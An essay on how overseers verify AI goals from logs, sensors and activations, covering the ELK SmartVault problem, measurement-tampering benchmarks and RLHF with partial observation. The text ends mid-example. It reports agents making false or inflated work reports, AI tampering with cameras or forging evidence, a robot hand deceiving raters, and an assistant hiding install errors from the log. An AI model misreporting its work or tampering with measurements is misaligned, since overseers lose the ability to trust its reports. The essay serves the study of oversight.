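# Checking high-level intentions against low-level observations when overseeing AI systems

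## What an overseer sees and what an overseer needs to know

Overseeing an AI system means judging whether it did what someone wanted. The overseer, which may be a person or another program, usually has to check an abstract, high-level goal, such as "the customer got the refund" or "the records are safe". It checks the goal against concrete observations, meaning anything it can record, such as commands, log lines, camera images and test results. The problem is to say when observations support a verdict about a high-level goal, and what has gone wrong when they don't.

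Much of the recent evidence concerns agents, which are AI models that act in steps by calling tools, such as a browser or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). Each action an agent requests, such as running a command or fetching a page, is a tool call. The transcript is the agent's own record of its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the agent's environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

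An agent's transcript often doesn't match the outcome of its work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, includes a complaint from a user who found that one of 15 files had never changed, although the agent had reported updating it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session they describe, an agent tried to repair a database with missing tables and said that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new routine was discarding every database command because each chunk of the file began with a comment.

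*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) treats the ability to detect failures as a precondition of all oversight, and auditing a log for past errors works only if the audit can establish what happened. The paper reserves "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation. By this definition, an overseer who blocks a deletion is exercising control, but needs the same knowledge as an auditor. In practice, a monitor does much of this work. A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads observations and raises alarms or blocks actions. Besides the transcript, these observations can include activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. The eight cases that follow range from a thought experiment about a guarded vault to coding agents deployed in 2026 and audits of a model's internals.

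### When observations settle the matter

Call everything that happened in one run, recorded or not, a history, and write H for the set of histories that could have happened. The function obs takes a history h to whatever the overseer has on record when h is what happened. The function goal takes h to one of two values, met or not met. The goal is checkable exactly when, for every pair of histories h and h′ in H,

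obs(h) = obs(h′) implies goal(h) = goal(h′).

In words, no two possible histories look the same to the overseer and yet differ on whether the goal was met.

This condition holds exactly when some rule v gives the right verdict from the observations alone, so that v(obs(h)) = goal(h) for every history h. If the condition holds, we can define v by choosing, for each observation, a history that produces it and returning that history's value of goal. Any such history will do, since they all have the same value of goal. Conversely, if v is always right, two histories with the same observations get the same verdict, so they must agree on the goal.

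obs sorts H into groups whose members look alike, and goal divides H into two parts. The goal is checkable when each group lies entirely within one part. Recording more can only split groups further, so it never makes a checkable goal uncheckable, though it doesn't help an overseer who reads the record badly.

Checkability is a demanding standard because one pair of histories, however improbable, is enough to violate the condition. Whether a goal is checkable also depends on what one includes in H. An overseer who forgets that a disk can fill up halfway through a copy will think a goal is checkable when it isn't.

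### A backup job

Suppose an agent must copy a company's records to a second server and then delete the originals. The goal is that a complete copy exists and the originals are gone. The overseer reads the log that the copy and delete commands write. Only four histories are possible, with invented probabilities:

| History | Probability | Log | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy, then deletion | 0.80 | copy finished, delete finished | met |
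| Truncated copy reported as successful, then deletion | 0.05 | copy finished, delete finished | not met |
| Failed copy, no deletion | 0.10 | copy error | not met |
| Failed copy, then deletion | 0.05 | copy error, delete finished | not met |

A complete copy and a truncated one leave the same clean log, so the goal is not checkable from the log. The log is clean in 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85 of runs. Given a clean log, the probability that the goal was met is 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, and one clean log in 17 comes from a truncated copy. Any rule for reading the log must give every clean log the same verdict. "Met" is wrong in 5% of all runs and "not met" is wrong in 80%, so no rule can have an error rate below 5%.

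Whether 94% is good enough depends on what the overseer does with it. An overseer could use a monitor that blocks deletion whenever the log contains a copy error. The monitor's false-negative rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks or flags. Without the monitor, the agent makes a bad deletion, one with no complete copy behind it, in 10% of runs, half of them after a visible error and half after a truncated copy. The monitor misses the truncated copies, so its false-negative rate is 50% and its false-positive rate is zero. (Blocking every deletion would give 0% and 100%.) The 94% and the 50% describe the same log, but the 94% is high because most copies are fine, not because the monitor catches the bad deletions.

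An overseer can fix the check with a checksum, a short number that a program computes from a file's contents and that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the contents change. Before the deletion, a separate program computes checksums for the originals and the copy and logs whether they match. A truncated copy then leaves a mismatch in the log, so the overseer can check whether the goal was met. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, lists checksums, database fields, test results and transaction receipts as possible evidence independent of the model's narrative.

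If the agent, rather than a separate program, writes the checksum line, H gains a fifth history, in which the copy is truncated and the agent writes "match" without computing anything. The goal is then uncheckable again. The same survey includes a similar physical case, in which a laboratory sensor returns a plausible number after a calibration fault.

### Three ways a check fails

This section sorts failed checks by what would have to change to fix them. The working categories are lost information, wrong translation and unclear goals, which are not standard terms in the field.

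A clean log may not show whether an agent met its goal, because success and failure can produce the same log. The overseer then has to record more or accept uncertainty. Yang and colleagues met this problem when they studied 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. For 56 of these claims, the records did not establish the state of the work, so the researchers could not determine how the claim departed from the facts, even though they had the session and the agent's admission.

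How much information an overseer loses depends on which record they read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review sets of files in 1,140 runs. The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final answer either claimed full coverage or omitted the gap. An overseer who reads only that answer often cannot tell a full review from a partial one, but one who has the tool calls can count the files the agent read. The researchers did this by searching the text that the tools returned for lines unique to each file.

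In a wrong translation, the observations contain enough information for the right verdict, but the overseer's rule for reading them gives the wrong one. Suppose the overseer of the backup job uses a script that checks only the last line of the log. If the copy fails and the deletion still runs, that line is "delete finished", so the script passes the run even though the line above it records the copy error.

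Robotics provides a fairly clean example. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, simulated manipulation tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi, and let them decide when they had finished. Claude Code declared success in 82% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 71%. A fresh judge then saw the final camera frames, which the agents had already received. On the 23 tasks in this analysis, the judge recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model without the history of the episode. These detection rates are meaningful only alongside the judge's false-positive rate, since a judge that marked every episode as a failure would reach 100%. Still, it looks as if the images usually showed the failure and the agents didn't use that evidence. They made most of their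 false claims without looking at the scene again.

Often it is harder to tell wrong translation from lost information. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected cases in which a customer-service agent claims, say, a refund that the database does not contain, and asked language models to pick them out from the transcripts. They did poorly. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing. No judge got above 0.65, even with the benchmark's full statement of the task in the prompt, apparently because confident closing language swayed them. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. So the text contained more than the judges got out of it, and that part is wrong translation. The distance from 0.83 to 1 could be either. (Advani labelled the false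 successes partly by the wording of the closing message, which ought to favour a classifier that counts words, but hiding the 30 main trigger words from the classifier barely changed its score.)

When the goal is unclear, better recording and better reading don't help, because nobody has decided which histories would count as meeting it. For example, "the records" could mean only the database entries, or it could also include the attachments that customers uploaded. If the agent copies every entry but none of the attachments, then deletes all the originals, an overseer who knows the complete history still can't tell whether the agent met the goal. In the notation, there are two candidate functions, goal₁ and goal₂, which agree on most histories but differ on this one. Somebody has to choose between them, preferably before the run.

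By Anthropic's practical test for this, a task is good if two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. Smyth and colleagues had to decide what counted as a "review". They counted a file as touched if the tools returned even one line unique to it. That standard is lenient, and a reader who thinks a review means reading every line would get a higher figure than 67.9% from the same transcripts.

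### Upwards from the observations, downwards from the goal

An overseer can work upwards from low-level observations or downwards from high-level intentions. Working upwards means summarising. Four thousand lines of copy output become "all files copied", which then becomes "backup complete". Each step applies an abstraction map, a rule that turns detailed descriptions into high-level ones, and many detailed descriptions may share one high-level description. The map is meant to drop detail, but it can drop a detail on which the goal depends. If the raw output contained byte counts and the summary leaves them out, nobody who reads only the summary can tell a complete copy from a truncated one.

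Working downwards means refining the goal into conditions that can be checked by observation. For the backup job, these might be that every file in the source listing has a counterpart on the second server, that the checksums match, and that deletion starts only after the comparison. Such conditions form a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program or system must do, often written in a formal language. Programmers have long worked this way and call it stepwise refinement. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) say that one specification refines another if every behaviour the first permits is also permitted by the second. Where the two differ in their level of detail, as with a queue and the array that implements it, an abstraction function connects them by interpreting concrete behaviours as abstract ones. The downward route therefore also needs an abstraction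 map, because without one there is no way to state that meeting the low-level conditions meets the goal.

The weak point is whether the individual steps add up to the intended result. Bai and colleagues added a check after each grasp and each placement, and the checks agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Yet telling the agent about failed actions only lowered the share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of success from 87.5% to 81.2%. Adding automatic retries lowered it to 75% but didn't improve task success. With 60 episodes per condition and 16 failures, the first drop is a single episode. But whatever the statistics, a robot can pick up and put down every block correctly and still build the wrong thing.

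*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes what a full chain of conditions must cover for a delegated task. Someone has to establish that the agent interpreted the request correctly, that the person had the authority to make it, that each action was permissible at the time, and that the environment executed it as assumed. Someone also has to observe the final state and the important side effects, and failures have to trigger containment or recovery. The conditions for the backup job cover much less. For example, they don't rule out a second server that anyone on the internet can read.

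### Late detection, and goals that span many runs

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering and monitoring machines, has studied a condition similar to the checkability condition since the 1990s. Sampath and colleagues defined it in 1995 and called it diagnosability. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the work to two companies that had few sensors and many faults to diagnose. Ford wanted to detect faults in exhaust systems while the car was running, and Johnson Controls had heating and ventilation equipment whose faulty parts were hard to reach. In the heating system that Sampath's group modelled, an observer had to infer a stuck valve or a failed pump from a flow sensor and a pump pressure sensor. The group also modelled the possibility that the sensors would fail, and it is sensible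 to allow for failures in a log too.

A fault is diagnosable if an observer can detect every occurrence of it with certainty within a bounded number of subsequent events. A counterexample is a pair of event sequences that look the same to the observer, although one contains no fault and the other continues arbitrarily long after the fault. Methods from the early 2000s search for such pairs in polynomial time by running two copies of the model together and matching their observable events.

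This is the pair h and h′ again, with time added. Time matters because diagnosability lets the observer wait before detecting a fault. Suppose a nightly job tries to restore the records from the copy. It would expose every truncated copy within a day, making truncation a diagnosable fault, but the originals would already be gone. An overseer who has to approve an irreversible action needs to be able to check the goal, or at least the part that matters for the decision, from the record up to that moment.

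The frame also assumes that a single history decides whether the goal was met. But some goals are properties of sets of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties. One example is mean response time over all executions. Another is noninterference, a confidentiality policy under which commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. To check it, an overseer needs to know whether low-clearance users would have seen the same thing in a run without the secret commands, and even a perfect recording of the original run does not contain that information. To be sure that the backup log leaks nothing about confidential records, the overseer would have to compare runs on different records. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also classifies requirements about knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

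Refinement, which restricts a system to some of its permitted behaviours, is also less safe for such goals. If every run of a system has some property, so does every run of a more restricted version. Clarkson and Schneider show that this guarantee doesn't hold for hyperproperties. Their example is a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit permits only behaviours that the original permitted, but it reveals the secret on every run.

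## A vault guarded by an AI and watched by cameras

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The vault is full of sensors and actuators, and the right combination of actions can stop even a sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't work out which actions to take, so an AI operates the vault.

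The AI uses a neural network, called the predictor, to forecast from the video so far what the camera will show if the vault carries out a candidate sequence of actions. People watch forecast videos and judge whether the outcome is good, and a model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches many action sequences for one whose forecast gets a good rating. This lets people choose between plans they couldn't follow step by step, much as a patient can tell that a knee has stopped hurting without understanding the operation.

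But some plans lead to a good video even though the diamond is missing. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the room in front of the lens. The system can choose such a plan without any wish to deceive, because it searches for forecasts that people like, and a video of a fake diamond scores as well as a video of a real one. Training on human ratings has the same problem. Since the same video can appear whether or not the diamond is safe, the owner can't use it to check that the goal was met.

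Christiano and colleagues think it is a good idea to install many independent sensors, such as cameras pointed at each other so that tampering with one shows up on another, but they don't want to rely on them. A set of sensors may be enough for one AI but not for another that is better at finding plans, and they want a method that works however capable the AI becomes. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Each extra sensor distinguishes some histories that used to look alike, but a plan that fools every sensor still leaves two histories with the same readings. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, describes an extreme case in which tampering disconnects the cameras and actuators from the world and connects them to a convincing simulation. After that, no test the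 owner runs will reveal anything wrong.

### A reporter that reads the predictor

To forecast correctly that a doctored camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the doctoring into account somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report it. Their first proposal goes as follows:

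1. Train the predictor on video as before.
2. Attach a second output to it, the reporter, which reads the activations that the predictor computes on the way to its forecast and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"
3. Let a weak AI operate the vault for a while. People can follow everything it does, and if it tampers with a camera, they notice. Record their answers to the questions.
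4. Train the reporter to give the same answers.
5. Question the reporter about plans that people can't follow, and reject any plan for which it reports that the diamond is gone or the video is false.

The activations add no information to the owner's record, because they are computed from the video so far and the list of actions, which the owner already has. The owner therefore can't use them to distinguish two histories with the same video and actions. The predictor contributes by working out where the actions lead, using regularities it learned in training. An owner who judges by the forecast video alone is missing information, while one who also has the actions may have enough information but can't interpret it. The reporter is an attempt to translate that information for the owner.

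To show how that translation can go wrong, the ARC report supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, where an arrow from "robber enters" to "alarm rings" means that the alarm depends on the robber. The people's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

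A reporter called the direct translator computes the people's variables from the predictor's. To answer a question about the diamond, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and returns the matching location. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video, the actions and the forecast from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer to any question.

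For the question "Is the diamond in the room?", the reporters would answer like this:

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, slowly enough to appear on camera, and takes the diamond | A screen going up, then a diamond | No | No | Yes |
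| A robber does the same, but the screen goes up between two camera frames | A diamond throughout | No | Yes | No |

The training data contains only situations that people understand. In these situations the two reporters give identical answers, so they have the same training error and the data doesn't favour either one. Labelling mistakes may even favour the human simulator, because it copies them, while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly.

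A direct translator is also only as accurate as the predictor. If a robber fools the predictor too, a faithful translation of the predictor's state will be false.

### When the AI has no concept of a diamond

It would help to have training cases in which the video fools people but somebody knows the right answer. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get them, such as having one person operate the vault and try to fool another who watches the video. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. Labels from the operator penalise a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that reasons as a person would and checks all 100. That second reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it will still miss an attack based on a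 fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants could do research and teach people the missing facts, so that operators could build harder cases. However, the predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. There is no guarantee that explainable science can produce the same knowledge with similar resources. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wanted a solution that requires only slightly more resources than training the original AI, which rules out waiting until science can explain what the predictor knows.

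A more speculative idea is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, and use it to label the cases. But the best model may have no variable for diamonds or robbers, in which case people who adopted it couldn't tell where the diamond was. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of concepts in which a model describes the world. People might think in terms of solid objects while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. Or the AI might use high-level laws of social behaviour that never mention what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues treat these simple mismatches mainly as illustrations. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's concepts as abstractions at all. They point out that researchers could make sense of some of the structure inside large language models, but couldn't explain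 much of the rest.

The direct translator is an abstraction map from the predictor's detailed description to people's coarser one. Somebody could write down such a map in the backup example, since the overseer's description and the program's use the same definitions of a file and a checksum. Nobody can write down the map for the vault, and other maps also fit the training answers.

### Penalties, and how each one fails

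If the two reporters answer alike in training, perhaps training can tell them apart by how they are built. One can choose the reporter R that minimises

error(R) + λ · penalty(R),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters have the same error, so the one with the lower penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues examined such proposals in a game between a "builder", who suggests a penalty, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world in which the human simulator still wins.

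If the penalty is on complexity, the direct translator wins as long as its description is shorter than the human simulator's. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The breaker replies that the simulator's length is fixed, whereas the translator's can keep growing with the size of the predictor. If the predictor describes a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, the definition of how many people are in it gets longer and longer, and the translator may eventually become longer than the simulator. The report notes, however, that this example can't go on forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity.

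A penalty on computation looks more promising. To answer a single question, the human simulator has to run through a person's reasoning about the whole scene, but the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But with, say, 10 trillion variables, even looking things up can take a lot of computation, and the simulator may need only a modest amount if the training cases don't call for difficult reasoning. Adding very hard cases doesn't obviously help, because neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for example. Still, Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a cleverly chosen set of cases that gives the translator a lasting advantage, and they left the idea open.

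Another proposal was to penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the diamond's location before the final image, so the direct translator can stop early, while the human simulator needs the image. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, people are bound to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet settled. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict what people will believe therefore finishes sooner than an honest one.

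The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its contest in early 2022. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 32 of them won between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. One family of proposals suggested penalising reporters whose answers vary too little, because when a safe vault and a hacked one produce the same video, the human simulator has to give the same answers for both, but the direct translator doesn't.

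A reporter can get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a starting number for generating arbitrary choices. It uses the seed to pick one of the situations that people would consider compatible with the video, then describes that situation. If people would suspect tampering behind 5% of such videos, the reporter reports tampering in about 5% of cases. Its answers vary as much as required, but the videos it labels as false aren't necessarily the ones that are false.

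Another proposal used a series of attempts by the robber with the screen. The screen goes up in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, whereas the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps when the predictor's state has changed only slightly. But a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its description as sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse the meaning, so the direct translator's answer has to jump too.

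None of these counterexamples comes from a trained network. A penalty loses the game if it fails in even one coherent world, however unlikely, just as one pair of histories is enough to make a goal uncheckable. A loss is therefore weak evidence of how often the penalty would work in practice. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on today's models might fail on more capable ones with little warning. According to the report, Christiano then saw perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

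### Does the AI have to share the concept?

ELK allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien but requires it to "know" about the diamond in a way that improves its forecasts. On one view, these assumptions are compatible only if "diamond" is a natural concept, one that is simple for both people and the predictor and useful to both for roughly the same reasons. Otherwise, the argument goes, the problem has no solution. There would be no natural dividing line between the direct translator and the human simulator, and specifying the translator would already require everything the predictor had learned.

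It matters that the concept is useful for the same reasons, because there are very different ways to track one object. A port can track a ship by radar or through customs forms and insurance claims. Both may give its position, but someone with only the paperwork can't say much about where the ship will be in ten minutes. Several of the penalties assume that these reasons overlap. For example, the penalty on late results makes sense only if the predictor computes events in roughly the order they happen.

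Christiano and colleagues accept part of this. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal criteria require that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact and that this improves the forecasts. This requires less than a shared natural concept, since the feature could be an untidy function of millions of activations. The main question is whether people could pick out the right translation of such a feature. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the correct correspondence might "click into place" once people found it, but they weren't satisfied with that answer because they couldn't describe how anyone would recognise it for an arbitrary predictor.

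A different objection, from logic, applies even to a reporter that actually translates. Translating means assigning a meaning to the predictor's internal state, and training checks only that the resulting answers agree with people's answers. Many wrong assignments can pass this check. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no training answers, and the predictor has 10 million on-off features that behave like coin tosses. About 10 of them will match all 20 answers by chance, since 10,000,000/2²⁰ ≈ 9.5. A reporter that interprets one of these features as "the diamond is in the room" will match every training answer, even though the feature has nothing to do with the diamond.

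Collecting more answers nearly eliminates such accidents. With 40 answers, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.00001. But more answers don't rule out a reporter that works out what people would say and then finds some interpretation of the predictor's state that makes it true. Such a reporter is in effect a human simulator, and it passes every test based on people's answers. *ELK Thought Dump*, a set of notes that relates ELK to ideas in philosophy, also treats semantics, the ascribing of meaning, as central to the problem. If this is right, the reporter should learn from people who analyze networks and can say what a given part computes.

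### Diamonds in Python

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research turned part of this into an experiment. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that a result looks good when it isn't. The researchers built four text datasets in which this sometimes happens.

In the dataset closest to the thought experiment, each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that initially contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code that may change the vault. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive because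 a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has overwritten the functions that report the shine and print the contents.

Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there. Each dataset has a trusted part, with easy cases in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part in which they sometimes don't. The diamond training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake, so the diamond is missing in one in five of the untrusted programs where all three measurements are positive.

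Training started with a language model that learned to predict the measurements, tampered ones included, and so played the part of the predictor. The researchers then tried to turn it into a detector of fake positives without using the true labels of any untrusted case. Most of their methods trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's activations:

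- The tampering-evidence probe uses failed attempts. If a robber fakes the hardness but not the shine, the measurements disagree, and anyone can see that without knowing where the diamond is. The probe learns to tell such inconsistent cases from trusted ones. The hope is that it also reacts to tampering that succeeds.
- The "dirtiness" probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the guess that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
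- Probing after concept erasure first removes what the activations reveal about the measurements. If d is the average activation vector when all measurements are positive minus the average when at least one is negative, scaled to length 1, the method replaces each activation vector z by z − ⟨z, d⟩d. A probe trained on the trusted cases then has to use something else, ideally the presence of the diamond.
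- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole network but leaves some untrusted cases out of part of the training, so that the network has less reason to connect signs of tampering with a positive forecast.

The simple baselines included training on the trusted cases alone, which is close to the first proposal in the ELK report. The researchers used probes trained on the true labels as an upper bound. They scored each method by AUROC, here the chance that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake one. The table also gives the starting models' AUROC for predicting whether all measurements would be positive, which measures the quality of the predictors rather than tampering detection.

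| Dataset | Goal | Measurements | AUROC for predicting measurements | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | The diamond is in the vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | 0.91 | The tampering-evidence probe did best; the baselines failed |
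| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three properties of a rewritten version | 0.75 | The tampering-evidence probe beat the baselines but not the ceiling |
| Functions | A function is correct | Test results | 0.80 | No method beat the baselines |

The stories give the clearest sign that ARC's worry had some basis. GPT-4 wrote them, and in some of them the AI forges the bank's website instead of earning the money. Some probes trained with the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank forgeries above real profits. A detector that checked only whether the measurements were positive would score about 0.5, so what these probes learned from the easy cases made them perform worse than that simple check. But the stories couldn't be checked against real events. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "truth" about the money, so an error in its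 judgment could affect either.

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well the best methods did. In their detailed results, they say that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamonds or the stories, but in their discussion they say that some almost matched it on both. The diamond test was also easier than the setting suggests, because they left out cases in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. These cases made up half of the data they generated. An overseer using such a detector would meet them and have to decide what to do about them.

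An overseer also needs a threshold for blocking a plan, which determines the false-negative and false-positive rates. An AUROC doesn't provide that threshold, and none of the probes outputs a calibrated probability that could be used to choose it.

The tampering-evidence probe needs several measurements that can disagree and tampering that sometimes fails. Roger and colleagues note that the text and function datasets contain no strong traces of failed tampering, and they suspect this might explain the poor results there. The probe's successes are also limited evidence that it would work in the SmartVault, where the worrying plan is the one that fools every sensor. The datasets were also fixed in advance, so the experiment did not search for tampering that the probes would miss.

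### After the benchmarks

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up by the same group, argues that this narrower problem is more likely to be solvable than the general one of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Some readers doubted that it would be very useful, since nobody can build several robust measurements of the same outcome for most important tasks. The backup job is an exception, because checksums, file counts and a trial restoration all measure whether the copy is complete.

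*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) reports strong performance on measurement tampering detection with a different approach. It trains an ensemble of classifiers and encourages them to disagree confidently, but only on some of the cases. In the vault, one classifier might then learn "the diamond is there" and another "all the sensors are positive", instead of a single network mixing both ideas. The paper describes the result as a positive early sign, and it is encouraging, but the trusted cases fit both ideas equally well, so an overseer still needs another reason to trust one classifier over the other.

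The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved away from asking a reporter questions. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for the reason the predictor forecasts a diamond. In ordinary cases, the reason is that the diamond is there and objects stay where they are. If the predictor forecasts the same image for some other reason, the overseer should be suspicious, even without knowing what that reason is. This would avoid translating the predictor's concepts one by one, but it needs a precise account of what an explanation of a network's behaviour is, and ARC didn't have one.

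EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested simpler anomaly detectors on language models trained to behave abnormally when certain names appeared in the prompt. The group trained the detectors on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. In the original version, a detector could get everything right by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob", so the group made the task harder by using many different names. In a later update, detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, a model of about the same size that the group had trained in the same way, so an overseer can't rely on a detector that works on one model to work on another. Success depended largely on how far apart the model's activations were for prompts that triggered the abnormal behavior and prompts that didn't. The group called the results discouraging.

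By 2026 the worst-case problem was still open. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's returning executive director describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training and use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere. The plan assumes that such explanations exist, which the director considers very likely, and that finding one isn't much harder than training the network, which the director gives less than even odds. The director thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. To show how far the work has to go, the director notes that nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems without running it.

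## A rater who sees the log but not the machine

Four years before the vault report, Paul Christiano worked on real systems that people judged by video. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. They showed a person two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model, a network that scores each moment of behaviour, so that the clips people preferred got higher totals. The agent learned to maximise this score while people kept comparing new clips. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way to train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

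OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. It also describes a failure. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was holding it. The raters had to judge depth from a flat image, and they rewarded the pose. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

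Before the lines were added, a grasp looked much the same as a hand hovering in front of the object, so the problem was mainly lost information. (A more careful viewer might have noticed the difference, in which case some of it was wrong translation.) More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because each new clip would have been just as misleading. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training prevents some odd behaviour, but in their example the rater could see what was wrong. An agent trained only on early comparisons of the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to endless rallies that a rater could mark down.

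Christiano and colleagues also changed some goals to fit what raters could see. The standard versions of their robotics tasks subtract points for turning the joints with a lot of force (high torque). They dropped this penalty because torque isn't visible on video. This is reasonable in a simulation, but the owner of a real robot may care about strain on its motors, and the robot won't learn to avoid it from ratings of videos.

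### What the rater believes

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of RLHF under partial observability, where raters see only part of what happened. In their main example, an assistant installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and then CUDA, the software that lets programs compute on the chip. The rater reads the log but never inspects the machine. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally contains an error. But the assistant can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages, so that a failure leaves none in the log.

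The rater has to guess from the log what happened. Let B(h | o) be the probability that the rater assigns to history h after seeing observation o, and let G(h) be how much the rater would value h if they knew it had happened. The rater's expected value for o is then the average of G(h) over all histories, weighted by B(h | o). The belief matrix B has a row of these probabilities for each observation and a column for each history, so the vector BG contains the expected value for every observation.

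For a simpler case than the CUDA example, suppose success is worth 5 and failure −5, and the rater thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.9. The belief matrix is:

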